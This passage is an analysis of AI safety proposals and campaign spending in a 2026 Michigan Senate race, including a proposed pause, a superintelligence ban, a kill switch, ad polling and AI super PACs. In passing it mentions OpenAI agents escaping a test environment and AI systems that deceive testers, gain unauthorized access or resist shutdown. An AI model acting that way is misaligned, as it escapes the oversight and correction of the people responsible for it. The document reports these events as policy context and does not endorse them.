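The safety proposals drew less attention than public ownership but matter more for judging ABF's ad. El-Sayed wanted an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to evaluate frontier models before release. "We don't let pharmaceutical companies test their own drugs," he argues in his platform. But drug companies run or pay for most trials of their products, and the FDA reviews the results. An "FDA-style" agency could therefore mean government testing or government review of the companies' tests. Review would cost much less, but companies could mislead the agency more easily. It is also unclear from the platform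 whether the agency could refuse a release, as the FDA can.

Other measures were fairly concrete:

- Independent testers would try to provoke deception, manipulation and coercion in a model before its release.
- Developers would test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, in coordination with federal health and emergency agencies.
- AI that helps build other AI would face the same safety review as the models it produces, and there would be limits on agents creating more agents.
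- Sellers of AI chips would have to know their buyers, and regulators could trace the chips.
- Companies would report harm from AI to regulators, much as drug makers report side effects.
- AI could not deny medical care, fire weapons on its own, conduct surveillance without a warrant or decide whom to hire or fire.

Some of these depend on definitions that El-Sayed did not supply. For example, if a manager always hires the applicant a program ranks first, it is unclear whether the program "makes" the hiring decision. El-Sayed also wanted developers to meet standards for explaining why a model gave an answer. Researchers can only partly explain this, so a strict standard would keep every frontier model off the market, while a loose one would add little.

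Most of the testing would happen before a model's release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own test, so a pre-release review could have come too late. El-Sayed's limits on agents and his reporting rule address that risk more directly, although he wrote them before the break-in.

### The call for a pause

By September El-Sayed wanted to go further than his June platform. On September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, El-Sayed posted a video backing a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). He argued that competition with China or between companies could lead someone to build products "that slip human control". Four days later he told CBS's *Face the Nation* that AI development was outpacing safety and needed public oversight, according to CBS News'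 *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI* (2026).

In June, El-Sayed already supported a treaty that would include the power to pause dangerous development. In September, he wanted an immediate pause that did not depend on a treaty.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

El-Sayed built his October plan on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on September 3. The sponsors had not yet released the bill's full text, so it was unclear how much support it would receive, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

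The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The word "match" makes this definition very broad, because a system about as capable as a person would qualify. Many people use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, wrote that the labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If so, the ban could cover the companies' next models, and perhaps some existing ones.

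The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

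The sponsors argued that they were partly holding the companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. Those commitments left each company to judge whether that had happened, while the bill would give that decision to the government.

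### What the October plan added

*AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026) set out the second plan for the campaign in El-Sayed's voice. It kept the June platform and added stricter controls on frontier AI.

| Subject | El-Sayed's position by September 18 | Position on October 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | A pause, without detailed terms | A freeze on training and release until rules and enforcement exist and independent scientists certify safety |
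| Superintelligence | A treaty with power to pause dangerous development | A permanent ban |
| AI that improves AI | Safety review and limits | A ban on recursive self-improvement |
| Regulator | An agency to evaluate models before release | A cabinet-level agency that can inspect labs, block releases and order shutdowns |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports, with no deadline | A report to the government within 24 hours |
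| Shutdown | No specific requirement | A "kill switch", with regular drills |
| Data centers | Binding standards; local and state moratoriums | New AI data centers wait during the pause |

El-Sayed's plan is least clear about how the pause would end. He wanted independent scientists to certify safety but did not specify who would choose them or whether they would certify the models, the rules or both. He also wrote in the plan that development should stop until guardrails "ensure all risks to human safety are eliminated". No regulator applies that standard to drugs or cars, and nobody could meet it for AI. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, a government that disliked the pause could end it quickly by setting weak rules. El-Sayed's test protects against that, but taken literally it could make the pause permanent.

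The plan also doesn't define the "most powerful" systems it would freeze. A limit based on computing power would be easy to administer, but it could miss a model that reaches the same ability more efficiently. Limiting ability directly would require testing models, which developers can't do before training them.

El-Sayed's definition of superintelligence raises a similar difficulty. He would ban AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks", a somewhat higher threshold than the Sanders bill's "match or exceed", but also any AI that "could escape human control". The second criterion might apply to models that existed in July, since OpenAI's agents had already escaped a test environment. The ban on self-improvement also needs a boundary, because engineers already use AI to write code for new models. He described the forbidden process as AI taking "control" of frontier research, which seems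 to allow AI assistants but leaves unclear how much work they may do.

The kill switch proposal would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their strongest systems, and would require cloud companies and data centers to cut off access on a lawful order. Part of the proposal comes from the Lieu–Moran bill in the House. The switch would work on computers whose owners obey the order, but not on a model that people have already downloaded and run on their own machines.

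The reporting rule would apply when a system escapes its test environment, gains unauthorized access or deceives its testers. A separate bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would allow seven days for reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The length of the deadline may matter less than when it starts. Sanders's office wrote that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay.

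The new agency would be funded by industry fees, publish any exemptions and have a scientific board chosen by outsiders. El-Sayed called it both "cabinet-level" and "independent", but a president can normally dismiss a cabinet member at will. If Congress had created the agency in 2026, a president who called the danger a hoax would probably have chosen its head. El-Sayed wanted dangerous test results to trigger an automatic response, which could limit that problem as long as officials could not change the tests.

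El-Sayed's proposed pause on new AI data centers also went beyond the position he held in August. It would apply nationwide, making it in effect a federal moratorium, though ordinary data centers could apparently go ahead. He did not explain what would happen to projects already under construction, such as the Saline Township campus.

### The arguments over a pause

The most common objection to a pause is that China would continue developing AI while American companies stopped. El-Sayed answered that a race does not justify building something nobody can control. He also wanted a binding treaty on large training runs, and the Sanders bill would add export controls. These measures would help, but a treaty takes years, and El-Sayed wanted the freeze immediately. China had also dismissed the American companies' milder proposal for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of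 TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Supporters of a pause often cite endorsements from AI executives. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei favored trying to slow down on a similar condition. These statements are good evidence for negotiating with China, but weak evidence for an American pause that does not wait for the outcome of those negotiations.

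Enforcement is another problem. At a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, objected that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This seems exaggerated for the first years of a pause, because frontier training needs large data centers and enormous numbers of specialized chips, which governments can track without watching everyone's computers. El-Sayed's chip controls would be a start. The objection gets stronger over time, because better methods let smaller groups train equally dangerous models with fewer chips.

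*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by company employees, said that the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It supports El-Sayed's claim that no company will slow down alone, but also suggests that he was asking for the pause before anyone knew how to run it. One signatory warned that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse.

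El-Sayed's case is strongest if the danger is near and irreversible, because waiting for good tools could then be a worse mistake than acting without them. His plan cited odds "as high as 10%" that AI could end humanity within the next decade. Such figures are personal judgments, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate them. Someone who believed even a much smaller figure could reasonably accept a clumsy pause, while someone who thought the danger remote would have little reason to accept the economic cost and the risk of falling behind China.

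### The arguments over public ownership

David Sacks called Sanders's stock plan a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). El-Sayed's version is more vulnerable to the nationalization charge because the public would control the boards. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that the public should have some equity in AI companies but that he could not support a 50% stake, Fortune (2026) reported.

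When asked about companies that make no profit, Sanders replied that Americans could not lose money on stock they got for free. Americans would pay nothing for the stock, but existing shareholders, including pension funds, would lose half their stake, and investors might demand better terms before financing new data centers. Sanders argued more broadly that the public deserves a share because AI companies profit from humanity's "collective intelligence".

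Supporters have some legal support for collecting the tax in stock. LPE Project cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The decision does not settle whether a federal tax on half of a company is a "direct tax", which the Constitution would require Congress to divide among the states by population.

The most serious safety problem with public ownership is probably a conflict of interest. A government that owned half of OpenAI and paid voters a dividend from its profits would lose money whenever it delayed a model. El-Sayed recognized part of this problem, asking Bridge Michigan to imagine "what happens if the public owns half the stock" and nobody enforces the safety rules. He wanted strong regulation alongside ownership and suggested basing it on federal bank supervision. A separate agency would reduce the conflict, though its head and the public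 directors might answer to the same politicians.

During the primary, Mallory McMorrow's spokesperson made a more practical objection to El-Sayed's idea of regulating AI companies as utilities, calling Michigan's utility regulation "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". Utility regulators mostly set prices for services that change slowly, so their methods would suit electricity for data centers better than testing new models.

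### ABF's contrast on September 18

El-Sayed had proposed more detailed safeguards on frontier AI than Rogers, so if ABF wanted voters to think he favored weaker ones, the contrast was false. He had called for independent testing, reporting of harm, review of AI that builds AI, and a pause. Rogers had called for a framework without naming a test, an agency or a penalty. El-Sayed's proposals were also more detailed on national security, the subject of the ad, and included chip tracking, tests for biological weapons and a ban on any role for AI in nuclear command.

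ABF could honestly have attacked El-Sayed's remedies instead. In August, Le Mahieu had already written in the conservative Daily Wire, in *The Bernie Sanders Proposal Not Extreme Enough For Abdul El-Sayed*, that El-Sayed wanted a "system of public control". ABF could also have argued that Rogers's modest approach had a better chance of becoming law. That argument has some force, because El-Sayed himself doubted that even a data center bill could pass under Trump. But Rogers had not backed a particular AI safety bill, so nobody could compare his approach's chances with those of El-Sayed's plans.

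ABF could also have fairly criticized El-Sayed on child safety, its favorite subject. El-Sayed's June platform contains no measure specifically for children who use chatbots, and none that would make companies liable when a chatbot harms someone. Rogers had at least praised the child-safety provisions in the White House framework. An ad about children could have contrasted the candidates more accurately than one about national security, although Rogers had not offered a detailed plan for child safety either.

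### El-Sayed's attack on October 13

El-Sayed treated Rogers's record selectively too. In the October plan he wrote that Rogers "has dismissed concerns about AI as 'fearmongering'" while having up to $2.6 million invested in companies that could benefit from the AI boom. Rogers did make the remark, to students in March, and Heartland Signal published it in June. But El-Sayed's passage doesn't mention Rogers's August call for a data center moratorium or his September call for a national security framework. ABF had announced ads about the September call almost four weeks before the plan, so El-Sayed's campaign probably knew about it.

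The investment figure came from The Lever's report, though most of that money was not in data centers. El-Sayed also placed the attack right after Trump's "hoax" remarks and called Rogers Trump's "lackey". Readers could easily conclude that Rogers still shared Trump's view that AI needed no new safeguards, even though Rogers had publicly asked for some.

El-Sayed could have quoted the September statement and asked what it would require of OpenAI or Anthropic. Rogers had not published an answer, and the question would have supported El-Sayed's claim that voters could not rely on Rogers to control AI. But quoting the statement would also have informed voters that Rogers had asked for safeguards.

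## What other groups spent, and how the race ended

ABF's ad competed with many others in a race that, by October 9, was already the most expensive in Michigan's history. SLF PAC, a Republican super PAC, had spent $46.2 million opposing El-Sayed, according to Semblen. One of its ads accused him of wanting to defund the police.

### The ad buy as a share of the spending

Outside groups reported the following spending on the two nominees by November 2:

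| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul El-Sayed | $42.2 million | $153.3 million |
| Mike Rogers | $50.7 million | $54.0 million |

The four figures add up to $300.2 million, so a seven-figure buy is between 0.3% of the total (if ABF spent $1 million) and 3.3% (if it spent $9.99 million). The share was probably in the lower part of that range, because ABF had planned to spend at least $10 million on all its work in 2026 and had announced another seven-figure campaign four days earlier.

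It's unclear whether Semblen's tally includes attacks on El-Sayed during the Democratic primary, or whether it includes ABF's own money, but neither affects ABF's share much. If $30 million of the attacks came before August 4, for example, the total would fall to about $270 million and ABF's share would rise only to between 0.4% and 3.7%. The FEC publishes the underlying reports with dates, so primary and general election spending can be separated mostly by sorting them.

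ABF's ad praised Rogers, while about three quarters of the outside money on his side paid for attacks on El-Sayed. ABF's share therefore looks larger when compared only with spending on ads that supported Rogers. If the $50.7 million spent in Rogers's favor includes ABF's money, the group accounted for between 2% and 20% of it.

Rogers's campaign had raised $23.0 million by its last report before the election, compared with $53.8 million for El-Sayed's. Outside groups could buy ads to help Rogers, but a dollar from ABF bought less television time than a dollar from his campaign would have, because stations must offer candidates their lowest advertising rates in the 60 days before a general election and can charge outside groups much more.

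### The larger AI groups

Two networks with opposing goals dominated election spending on AI in 2026. Koltai (2026) traced their money in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat.

| Group | Known donors | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $125 million received from these donors; about $52 million paid out | Oppose rules that would "constrain" AI innovation |
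| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million received from Anthropic; $24.3 million passed to its super PACs | Safety rules and guardrails |
| ABF | None disclosed | At least $10 million planned for 2026 | Safeguards, without a pause |

Both of the larger networks divide their advertising by party. Leading the Future gave $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC that advertises to Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, which advertises to Republicans. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, funds three super PACs. It gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democratic candidates, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

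ABF competed most directly with Defending Our Values, since both backed Republicans who favored guardrails. Public First Action had announced $15 million for such Republicans, about twice what it had given to Defending Our Values in the filings Koltai examined. Unlike Public First Action, ABF did not also support Democrats, which made its ads fit more easily with conservative politics. But voters could assess Public First Action more easily, since they could at least find out that Anthropic paid for much of its work.

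Neither network had spent anything on the Michigan Senate race by August 3, and no other major AI industry super PAC had either, according to PolitiFact. It was checking El-Sayed's claim, in a debate with Haley Stevens, that "Big AI" super PACs were funding "the other person on this stage". Public First Action had paid for polling on the race, but not for ads. ABF entered the race about six weeks later. The industry may have stayed out of the primary because its support would have hurt Stevens, since El-Sayed readily used even the suggestion of it against her.

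Smaller groups also ran campaigns about AI. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million against two Republican senators. ABF's ad buy in Michigan could have been from less than half that amount to four times as much.

### Ads that don't mention AI

Most people who saw ads from the two big networks probably did not learn what the sponsors wanted. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The same donors ultimately paid for both ads. Public First Action's super PACs also ran ads in Texas supporting a Republican and a Democrat with opposite messages about Trump. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

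It makes sense for a group that cares mainly about how a politician will vote on AI bills to pick a sympathetic candidate and then run ads on whatever subject polls best. The winner knows who helped, but can't claim that voters endorsed a position on AI.

In Michigan, ABF instead made AI the subject of its whole ad. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia did the same, and his ad about the technology's risks was a rare exception in mid-September. Warner could cite experience on the Senate intelligence committee, and Rogers on the House committee. The main difference between the ads was who was responsible for the message. Warner was a sitting senator running for reelection, so he could be asked to defend every line of his ad and to act on it in the current Congress. ABF was making claims about Rogers, who held no office.

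Rogers later made the ad's central promise himself, in nearly the same words. In the week of October 12, he said that getting a security framework for AI through Congress would be "a top priority" for him, according to the Breitbart article *Poll Shows Mike Rogers Edging Out Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan Senate Race* (Knudsen, 2026). ABF may have borrowed the wording from something Rogers had said earlier, or Rogers may have adopted ABF's wording because it was useful.

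### The polls and the result

El-Sayed led narrowly when ABF announced its campaign, and his lead grew afterwards. Polls from different firms are hard to compare because each firm chooses and weights respondents differently. But five firms surveyed likely voters both in the weeks before September 18 and after mid-October: Glengariff Group, SSRS, Emerson College and two Republican firms, Trafalgar Group and InsiderAdvantage.

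| Pollster | Before September 18 | After mid-October | Change in El-Sayed's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glengariff Group | Rogers 46–44 | El-Sayed 51–45 | +8 |
| SSRS | El-Sayed 47–44 | El-Sayed 49–42 | +4 |
| Emerson College | El-Sayed 48–46 | El-Sayed 51–45 | +4 |
| Trafalgar Group | El-Sayed 46–45 | El-Sayed 47–46 | 0 |
| InsiderAdvantage | El-Sayed 47–45 | El-Sayed 47–46 | −1 |

El-Sayed's average lead in these polls grew from about 1 point to about 4, though the two Republican firms found almost no movement. Rogers's support barely changed in any of the polls, and most of the difference came from people who moved to El-Sayed.

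El-Sayed won on November 3 with 2,521,908 votes (52.6%) to Rogers's 2,180,444 (45.4%). Turnout passed 4.8 million, a state midterm record, and the Board of State Canvassers certified the results on November 23, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026). El-Sayed's 7.1-point margin was about 2 points wider than the average of the final polls. Rogers's share was almost exactly what those polls had predicted, so undecided voters seem to have gone mainly to El-Sayed.

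Rogers did better than three other Republicans on the same ballot, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. John James, who ran for governor, got 43.7%. In the count MIRS published as *Statewide — Executive Branch*, the party's candidate for attorney general got 44.7% and its candidate for secretary of state got 43.5%.

Many things other than ABF's ad could explain that gap, though a supporter of the group could cite it as a sign that the ad helped. Rogers was well known from his 2024 campaign, and outside groups spent heavily on him. He had also courted Democrats for months, and Stevens, who first supported El-Sayed after losing to him, later endorsed Rogers. Rogers and James also faced different kinds of opponents. Jocelyn Benson, the Democrat who beat James, had already won statewide office, while El-Sayed was further to the left than many of his party's voters.

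### ABF's claim that the ad worked

ABF did offer evidence of its own. In mid-October it gave Breitbart a poll of 600 likely Michigan voters, conducted from October 6 to 8, in which Rogers led by 46% to 44%. According to Knudsen, the accompanying memo credited part of his gain to his support for AI security measures and to ABF's work in publicizing it. The argument relied on three sets of figures:

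| Question | Rogers | El-Sayed |
|---|---|---|
| September survey, before seeing the ad | 43% | 44% |
| September survey, after seeing the ad | 47% | 45% |
| October survey | 46% | 44% |

ABF argued in its memo that the shift it had produced in the September survey then happened among real voters. The October poll only weakly supports this. In a poll of 600 people, each candidate's share has a margin of error of about 4 points. The change in that share between two such polls has a margin of roughly 5.6 points, so a rise from 43% to 46% could easily be chance. The margin for a change in the lead is more than 10 points.

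The dates are also a problem. The September survey appears to be a poll that the Tyson Group, a Republican firm, conducted from September 24 to 27. That poll had the same result, and the firm's next poll matches ABF's October figures and dates. If they are the same poll, ABF took its baseline about a week after announcing the ad campaign, when some respondents might already have seen the ad on television.

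Between the two surveys, AFP Action also began its larger ad campaign for Rogers, on October 1, and Rogers broke with Trump over Canadian tariffs at about the same time. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these events from those of ABF's ad. Other pollsters didn't find the same shift. Of more than thirty public polls begun after September 18, only the October survey had Rogers ahead.

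The result from within the September survey is somewhat better evidence, because comparing the same people before and after they saw the ad removes much of the random error. But ABF's published account mentions no comparison group, a serious weakness. Some undecided respondents will name a candidate when asked a second time, whatever they have just watched, and El-Sayed also gained a point after people saw an ad for his opponent. Others may guess what the pollster hopes to hear. Survey respondents also watch the whole ad with no competing messages, as few television viewers in Michigan did that fall.

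Rogers's defeat doesn't show that the ad failed. If ABF's figures are right and the ad moved the race 3 points in his favor, he would have lost by about 10 points without it, rather than by 7. Likewise, he could have won even if the ad had done nothing.

### How much AI mattered to voters

In the same October survey, 81% of voters wanted "further federal regulation of AI". That result is useful to a group lobbying Congress, but it is weak evidence of how people chose a senator, because a voter can want AI regulated and still decide on prices, health care or tariffs. National reporting in September had found no sign that AI was displacing the economy as voters' main concern. For AI to win Rogers many votes, people would have had to care a lot about it and also prefer his position to El-Sayed's.

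The second condition was probably harder to meet. El-Sayed wanted much stricter federal safeguards than Rogers did, so someone who cared enough about the danger to vote on it had a good reason to choose him. The ad's best audience was a narrower group of undecided voters who worried about AI but disliked the idea of a pause or public ownership. By slightly distancing Rogers from Trump, the ad might also have helped him with moderates who had little interest in AI policy.

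### What a better test would involve

A randomized test would avoid most of the problems in ABF's survey. A researcher recruits Michigan voters, asks whom they support, shows a randomly chosen half ABF's ad and the other half something irrelevant, such as a public service announcement, and then asks everyone again. Because the halves are chosen at random, any difference between their answers beyond random error is the effect of the ad. A third group could watch an ad in which Rogers talks about a more obvious subject, such as the cost of living, to test whether AI was a better subject for him.

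Such a test has to be large. With two groups of equal size, a race near 50%, and the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ d²

where *d* is the effect to be detected, as a fraction. For 3 points that gives about 4,400 people per group, and for 1 point about 39,000. Asking about voting intentions beforehand reduces these numbers a lot, because most people's first answer predicts their second. If it explained 80% of the variation, about 900 people per group would be enough to detect a 3-point effect. ABF's sample of 600 would have been too small even with a comparison group.

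A survey experiment still measures the effect of watching the ad once, when told to. To measure the campaign's effect on the vote, ABF could have withheld its digital ads from randomly chosen ZIP codes and compared election results there with results elsewhere. Knudsen reported that the group advertised on television and digitally, so this was possible for the digital part of the buy. Television ads are much harder to randomize because Michigan has only a handful of broadcast markets, and the Detroit market alone covers a large share of the voters.

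Past experiments give a rough idea of what ABF could have expected from its ad. The political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in randomized experiments and reported in 2020 that the average effect on vote choice was about 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A Senate candidate is less familiar than a presidential nominee, so an ad for one might do more. But if every voter in Michigan had seen ABF's ad and it had added 0.7 points to Rogers's share, he would have gained about 34,000 votes, fewer than the roughly 171,000 he needed to take from El-Sayed to win.
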